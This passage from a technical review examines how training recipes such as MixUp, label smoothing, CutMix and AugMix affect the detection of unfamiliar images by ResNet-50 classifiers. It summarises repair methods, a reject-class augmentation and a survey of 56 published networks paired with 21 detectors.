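In the example this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so familiar logits have shrunk by a further quarter relative to unfamiliar ones. A familiar image then stays ranked above an unfamiliar one only if its original logit was at least 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, times as large. Against an unfamiliar logit of 12, the familiar logit must have started at 16 or more, so the image that started at 20 keeps its rank and the one that started at 15 does not.

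The second proposition assumes that the reductions are unequal, so the explanation depends on measuring them. On the 200 ImageNet classes, MixUp and label smoothing reduced the maximum logit by a larger percentage on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, while random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed it on either. A likely reason is that softened labels directly limit the logits of training images but affect those of unfamiliar images only indirectly.

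### Two repairs

If most of the damage is in the logits, retraining the final layer should undo much of it. AugDelete, the first of two remedies by Xiong and colleagues, passes the training images through the trained network once and stores the features from the penultimate layer. It then retrains only the final layer on these features, with ordinary labels and without MixUp. Retraining on 10% of the training images gives most of the benefit, and 20% to 30% gives all of it.

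AugRevise trains a new network from scratch. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and trains on each ordinary image as well as on a MixUp blend. An additional loss separates the two in the logits. If m is the larger of the two mixing weights, this loss is lowest when

Σ_k exp(v_k) = (1/m) · Σ_k exp(ṽ_k)

where v are the logits of the ordinary image and ṽ those of the blend. For an even blend, the sum for the ordinary image should be twice as large as the sum for the blend. For a blend with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it should be only 1.11 times as large. Training ends with AugDelete.

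The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The fourth column is for the maximum logit at the 95% threshold.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 76.2% | 0.830 | 53.0% | 0.806 |
| Newer version | 80.9% | 0.728 | 84.8% | 0.799 |
| Newer version with AugDelete | 80.3% | 0.831 | 63.1% | 0.799 |
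| AugRevise | 77.7% | 0.848 | 49.1% | 0.826 |

AugDelete restored the AUROC of the maximum logit and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The restored AUROC strongly supports the diagnosis. However, at the 95% threshold, the repaired network still accepts ten percentage points more unfamiliar images than the older one. The AUROC of a detector that combines logits with nearest neighbours rose only from 0.658 to 0.775, compared with 0.867 for the older network. AugDelete does not change the features, so some of the damage must be in them.

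AugRevise detects unfamiliar inputs better than either torchvision version, but it loses about two thirds of the accuracy that the newer version gained over the older one, at least with the 100 epochs of training that Xiong and colleagues used. In their CIFAR-100 comparison with a plainly trained 18-layer network, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 82.1% and detection AUROC from 0.804 to 0.837.

### Augmentations that keep the original label

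Zhang and colleagues judge augmentation more favourably, finding in the OpenOOD tests that it often helps detection, especially when combined with a strong detector. Their conclusion is compatible with the finding that mixed and smoothed labels do harm, because all the methods they tested keep the original label except RegMixup, Pinto and colleagues' modified form of MixUp. The table shows the AUROC on the near group for an 18-layer ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes and for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000. The last column gives the same ResNet-50's AUROC on the far group.

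| Training | 200 classes, near, softmax confidence | 1,000 classes, near, softmax confidence | 1,000 classes, near, ASH | 1,000 classes, far, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Stylised images | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.782 | 0.949 |
| RandAugment | 0.832 | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.950 |
| AugMix | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.961 |
| DeepAugment | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.939 |
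| PixMix | 0.822 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.922 |
| RegMixup | 0.841 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.954 |

Only AugMix improved on ordinary training in every column. Its AUROC of 0.822 with ASH was the best near-group result in the benchmark. RandAugment made little difference except with ASH on the near group. Training on stylised images worsened detection with 200 classes and barely changed it with 1,000, so the evidence that it helps is weak outside the full-spectrum tests. AugMix isn't reliable on small images, since in the PixMix comparison it raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on CIFAR-10.

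PixMix's large advantage in its own tests also mostly disappears in the OpenOOD tests. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a gain of 0.060 on ImageNet, but in the OpenOOD tests with softmax confidence, PixMix gained less than 0.01 on 1,000 classes and lost 0.011 on the near group with 200 classes. The choice of unfamiliar inputs probably explains much of the difference, since the PixMix tests included noise, blobs and textures, while the OpenOOD near group contains photographs of objects. Fractal overlays may train a network to handle strange patterns but not to recognise that an animal is unfamiliar.

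Zhang and colleagues think that varied training images make a network rely less on superficial features, such as high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with a class. An unfamiliar image that contains such a pattern is then less likely to produce a confident answer. The opposite concern is that a network trained to ignore changes in appearance loses a useful signal. Both effects could be real, but the small changes with TrivialAugment and RandAugment suggest that neither is large for ordinary augmentation, or that they roughly cancel out. The losses with MixUp are much larger and come mainly from its labels.

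### Mixed and corrupted images as stand-ins for the unfamiliar

Blends could be useful to a detector if training treated them as examples of what the network should be unsure about. An even mixture of a cat and a dog belongs to no class, and Xiong and colleagues found that its maximum logit was hard to tell from that of a truly unfamiliar image. Pinto and colleagues built RegMixup on this idea. For each image x with label y, and a blend x̃ with mixed label ỹ, the network minimises

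loss = CE(p(x), y) + η · CE(p(x̃), ỹ)

where CE is the cross-entropy, p stands for the predicted probabilities, and η is usually 1. The first term teaches the network to be confident on ordinary images. The second can then use much stronger mixing than MixUp alone tolerates. Pinto and colleagues found α between 10 and 20 best, which puts more than nine in ten mixing weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting network was confident near either end of a blend and unsure everywhere between.

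In the original paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, RegMixup reached 97.5% accuracy on clean images and 83.1% on corrupted ones, higher than MixUp on both. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.896 with CIFAR-100, 0.967 with SVHN and 0.902 with Tiny-ImageNet, each higher than with ordinary training. Other groups found smaller benefits. In 200-class experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RegMixup only restored maximum-logit detection to the level of ordinary training. They found that it doesn't reliably give ordinary images larger logits than blended ones, which is why AugRevise has a separate loss for this. In the OpenOOD results with 200 classes, RegMixup's effect depended on the detector. It raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 with softmax confidence but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.794 with ASH.

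A more radical approach gives the images that stand in for unfamiliar inputs their own class. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues paste together two training images of different classes, as CutMix does, then apply a corruption such as noise, snow, fog or blur and label the result "reject". A network with K ordinary classes therefore learns K + 1, and the probability it assigns to the extra class is the detector's score. The pasting produces images between the known classes, and the corruption spreads them more widely.

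With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.752 for softmax confidence after ordinary training. Accuracy fell by one percentage point. In a separate timing test on Tiny-ImageNet, training took nearly twice as long.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tried making the reject class from other augmentations on CIFAR-10. MixUp images gave an AUROC of 0.909 and CutMix images 0.927, both slightly below the 0.935 from softmax confidence without an extra class. Corruption alone gave 0.994, almost the same as pasting and corruption together (0.995). Blends of familiar images therefore seem to be poor stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs when used alone, at least for training a reject class.

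These very high scores probably overstate how well the method detects unknown classes. The test sets included the resized copies of Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN, and a network trained to reject noisy images may respond to their noise rather than to the unfamiliar classes. The method is also designed to flag images with familiar labels in an unfamiliar style. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-R and a corrupted version of ImageNet, counting an alarm as correct. On ImageNet-R their AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.801 for softmax confidence. In full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues treat both kinds of image as familiar, so they would count the same alarms as errors.

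## A survey of published models

Many of the detection experiments used only one or two detectors, so their results may depend on the detector as much as on the training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, covered far more combinations by testing networks that other researchers had already trained. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 published ResNet-50 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar set and eight sets of unfamiliar images.

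The eight sets fall into four categories. The near sets contain photographs of classes that resemble ImageNet's, and the far sets contain plants, animals, textures and assorted objects. The extreme sets contain small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing. The synthetic set contains artificial images that imitate problems such as a faulty sensor.

Of the 56 networks, 22 were trained with some form of augmentation and 15 with adversarial training. Ten came from newer training recipes that change many things at once, and seven learned their features by self-supervised or similar methods. The other two were an ordinary baseline and a network with frozen random filters.

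All 56 models have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. The earlier studies that linked higher accuracy to better detection compared networks of different designs and sizes. If a large network beats a small one at both tasks, its size may explain both results, and a training method that raises accuracy without changing the size may not improve detection. Designs also differ in the typical strength of their activations, which many detectors rely on. With the architecture fixed, differences between networks must come from training or chance.

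### Accuracy and detection

Across the 56 networks, detection improves with accuracy up to a point and then gets slightly worse. Krumpl and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.19% and −0.082 for those above it. For all networks together it was 0.04, which shows neither trend.

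The rise comes mainly from adversarial training. A network trained adversarially with zero perturbation, which amounts to ordinary training, had an accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 0.889. With one of the largest perturbations, accuracy fell to 56% and AUROC to 0.745. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the correlation was also 0.38 among the adversarially trained networks alone and was not significant within the augmentation group.

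The correlation of −0.082 probably understates the decline. Krumpl and colleagues seem to have calculated their correlations from separate scores for every detector and test category, so large differences between detectors and between test sets obscure the differences between networks. When each network is given a single average AUROC, taken from the supplement, the correlation is about −0.58 among the 27 networks at least as accurate as the baseline.

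The table gives averages over all detectors and test sets for the baseline, ten of the augmented networks and the newer torchvision network. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the usual 95% threshold.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 3.6% | 0.891 | 42% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 0.897 | 41% |
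| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 2.7% | 0.895 | 40% |
| RandAugment | 77.7% | 3.3% | 0.888 | 43% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9% | 2.8% | 0.886 | 41% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9% | 0.881 | 46% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 2.4% | 0.880 | 46% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2% | 2.2% | 0.873 | 46% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 12.9% | 0.864 | 51% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 0.841 | 53% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 0.797 | 59% |
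| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9% | 41.3% | 0.743 | 63% |

The four networks with the lowest AUROC in the table were all trained on mixed labels. RegMixup, which also trains on unmixed images, stays close to the baseline. The methods that keep the original label lose at most about 0.02 AUROC. AutoAugment and AugMix are ahead of the baseline by 0.004 and 0.006, not much more than the 0.002 difference between the two ordinarily trained networks (0.891 and 0.889). The collection has no network trained with colour jitter alone. AutoAugment, which includes colour changes, is the closest substitute.

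Accuracy doesn't seem to cause the decline. Two of the newer recipes from the timm model library have accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15% but AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.757. Calibration doesn't reliably predict AUROC either. A third timm network has an ECE of 3.0%, better than the baseline's, and an AUROC of 0.835.

CutMix does worse than MixUp here, but it did better in the PixMix comparison on ImageNet. The two studies used different detectors and different unfamiliar images, and the published networks may also differ in mixing strength, so the survey can't establish which method is worse for detection in general.

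Robustness to corruption can also change independently of the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. DeepAugment with AugMix improved robustness to corruption much more than MixUp did in the tests by Taori and colleagues, but in this survey it lowered AUROC by only 0.005, compared with 0.05 for MixUp.

### The pairing of network and detector

An analysis of variance divides the differences in a set of scores among their possible sources. Krumpl and colleagues applied it to the AUROC scores for all combinations of network, detector and test set. The category of unfamiliar images explained 34.22% of the variance, which mostly reflects how much harder the near sets are. The choice of network explained 9.69% and the choice of detector 7.08%. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21.05%, more than their separate effects combined.

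An interaction is the part of a result that we can't predict by adding up separate effects. Krumpl and colleagues' results show one between the network and the choice of detector, maximum logit or ReAct, with nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection as the unfamiliar images. ReAct caps unusually large activations in the penultimate layer before the logits are computed. On the baseline network, the maximum logit accepted 30.6% of the unfamiliar images and ReAct accepted 16.8%. On the newer torchvision network, the maximum logit accepted 77.5% and ReAct 88.6%. Both detectors did worse on the newer network, but ReAct's acceptance rate rose more, making it the worse detector there despite being the better one on the baseline network.

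If the effects added up, ReAct's result on the baseline would be the baseline's average (23.7%) plus ReAct's average (52.7%) minus the overall average (53.4%), or 23.0%. The actual figure is 6.2 points lower, and that difference is the interaction for this pair.

With 56 networks and 21 detectors, some interaction would appear by chance. The published test statistic for the interaction is 8.47, which means the interaction is 8.47 times as large as random variation alone would produce, so chance accounts for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. The three-way interaction between network, detector and category explains 8.66% of the variance. Krumpl and colleagues regard it as systematic, but its test statistic is only 1.16, so most of it is probably noise.

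The pairing's share rises to about a third when the near sets, which contain the hardest images, are left out. Nearly all detectors do poorly on those sets, which hides the differences between pairings. Networks often varied most on the extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy. A detector that works well with one recipe may therefore fail with another, even on handwritten digits.

### Detectors suited to plain training, and steadier ones

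Several recent detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, work best or nearly best on the baseline network, where they were probably developed and tested. SCALE rescales an image's penultimate-layer activations according to how much of their total comes from the largest ones. Both detectors depend on activation patterns typical of ordinary training, and newer training recipes change these patterns.

GRAM and fDBD are steadier. Their average AUROC on the other networks was lower than on the baseline network by 0.017 for GRAM and 0.022 for fDBD. GRAM records how the responses of different filters vary together, in both early and late layers, and checks whether a new image falls within the range found in training. fDBD measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries at which the predicted class would change.

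Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, on validation images that included unfamiliar ones, so default settings can't explain the difference. A developer may have no unfamiliar images to tune on, and the specialised detectors could then do worse.

SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, compared with 6.54 for GRAM. This is partly because most of the networks were trained with neither mixed labels nor one of the newer recipes, so a detector that suits ordinary training can fail on a minority of them and keep a good average. Krumpl and colleagues recommend the established leaders for plainly trained networks, and detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM, for heavily regularised ones.

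They also tested whether detectors just flag images that the network would misclassify. This could explain why accuracy and detection often rise together, since a more accurate network misclassifies fewer familiar images that a detector could mistake for unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence is prone to this confusion. Its AUROC was 0.907 when the network had classified the familiar images correctly and 0.677 when it had misclassified them. The figures were 0.891 and 0.840 for nearest neighbours, and 0.897 in both cases for GRAM.

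Averaged over all detectors, AUROC was about 0.10 lower for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but the rise and fall with accuracy appeared in both groups. Mistakes on familiar images therefore can't fully explain the pattern. The networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, however, had nearly the same AUROC for both groups.

### Compressed features and overlapping logits

Krumpl and colleagues compared the penultimate-layer features of four networks on the ImageNet test images to find out why some detectors work so poorly with the newer recipes. The first four rows below give values relative to the baseline, and the last two give the share of iNaturalist images accepted at the 95% threshold.

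| Measure | Baseline | MixUp | CutMix | Newer torchvision recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the features | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average length of the feature vector | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| Share of activations near zero | 1 | about 1 | about 7 | about 100 |
| Accepted with the maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
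| Accepted with ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

Variance and length fall steadily from left to right, so the features occupy a smaller region. *One Model, Many Behaviors* describes this as progressive compression. The description fits the spread of the features, but not the number of directions they spread in. The effective number of dimensions is

(Σ_i v_i)² / Σ_i v_i²

where v_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. MixUp and CutMix lowered it, but the newer torchvision recipe doubled it. Features that vary in fewer directions therefore can't be what all three networks have in common.

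The maximum logits also cover a narrower range in these networks, and those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This fits Xiong and colleagues' explanation that mixed and smoothed labels shrink familiar logits more than unfamiliar ones. ReAct loses more than the maximum logit does because it also relies on a difference in the average activation of the penultimate units. In the baseline network, this average is nearly constant across familiar images but lower and more variable across unfamiliar ones. The contrast changes progressively from MixUp to CutMix to the torchvision recipe.

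### Shape, texture and frequency as predictors

Krumpl and colleagues adapted their networks from the collection of Gavrikov and Keuper, who had tested whether the kind of visual information a network relies on predicts how well it generalises. Gavrikov and Keuper found that reliance on low or high frequencies was a poor predictor on its own. They also tested reliance on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict.

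Networks that relied more on shape were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias was associated with higher accuracy only on sketches and other artistic images. Among these networks, it did not predict robustness to corruption, which agrees with the edge-drawing experiments by Mummadi and colleagues. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy was highest at an intermediate shape bias and lower on either side, but the size of the training perturbation also varied with shape bias.

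Shape bias and reliance on low frequencies had a correlation of 0.66 across the collection, with clear exceptions. For example, a network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the baseline, yet it kept a smaller share of its accuracy when only low frequencies remained (0.56 against 0.63).

Gavrikov and Keuper also examined the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. People recognise objects using a band about one octave wide, and networks use a wider one. The band's width correlated with accuracy on ordinary and corrupted pictures, but with many outliers, and some of the trend depended on the adversarially trained networks. The band's central frequency did not predict performance.

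Accuracy on one benchmark predicted accuracy on others better than any of these preferences did. ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on the other tests, excluding those with stylised or adversarially altered images. The figure for ImageNet-C̄, which uses dissimilar corruptions, was 0.83. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest ImageNet-C̄ for researchers who can run only one robustness benchmark.

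Gavrikov and Keuper tested every network on the same system with the same image preparation, which makes their measurements unusually consistent. They did this because published scores are often not comparable. For instance, some researchers had resized and cropped the ImageNet-C images a second time, which removes detail.

### Association and cause

Published networks differ in training length, optimiser and tuning as well as in augmentation method. The AutoAugment and RandAugment networks trained for 270 epochs and the AugMix network for 180. Of the collection's two PixMix networks, the one trained for 180 epochs has higher accuracy than the one trained for 90 (78.2% against 77.4%) but a lower AUROC (0.873 against 0.881). That difference is as large as several of the differences between augmentation methods.

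Most recipes also appear only once, so the survey cannot measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. At least one network may be listed twice, because the entry for style augmentation and one of the entries for stylised ImageNet training have identical accuracy and calibration error, and their AUROCs differ by 0.0001.

The survey shows that networks trained with MixUp, CutMix or the newer recipes tend to be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it can't show which part of the training recipe is responsible. That requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Xiong and colleagues ran such experiments and traced most of the torchvision network's drop in detection performance to MixUp and label smoothing. No comparable experiment has yet isolated the effect of CutMix on ImageNet.

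Because the architecture was fixed, the results may apply only to ResNet-50. As a preliminary check, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate, but detection of unfamiliar inputs was no better. Nearest neighbours, GRAM and other detectors based on distances or feature statistics performed fairly well, while those that reshape activations did much worse. Four networks are too few to show how strongly detection in transformers depends on the pairing of training recipe and detector.
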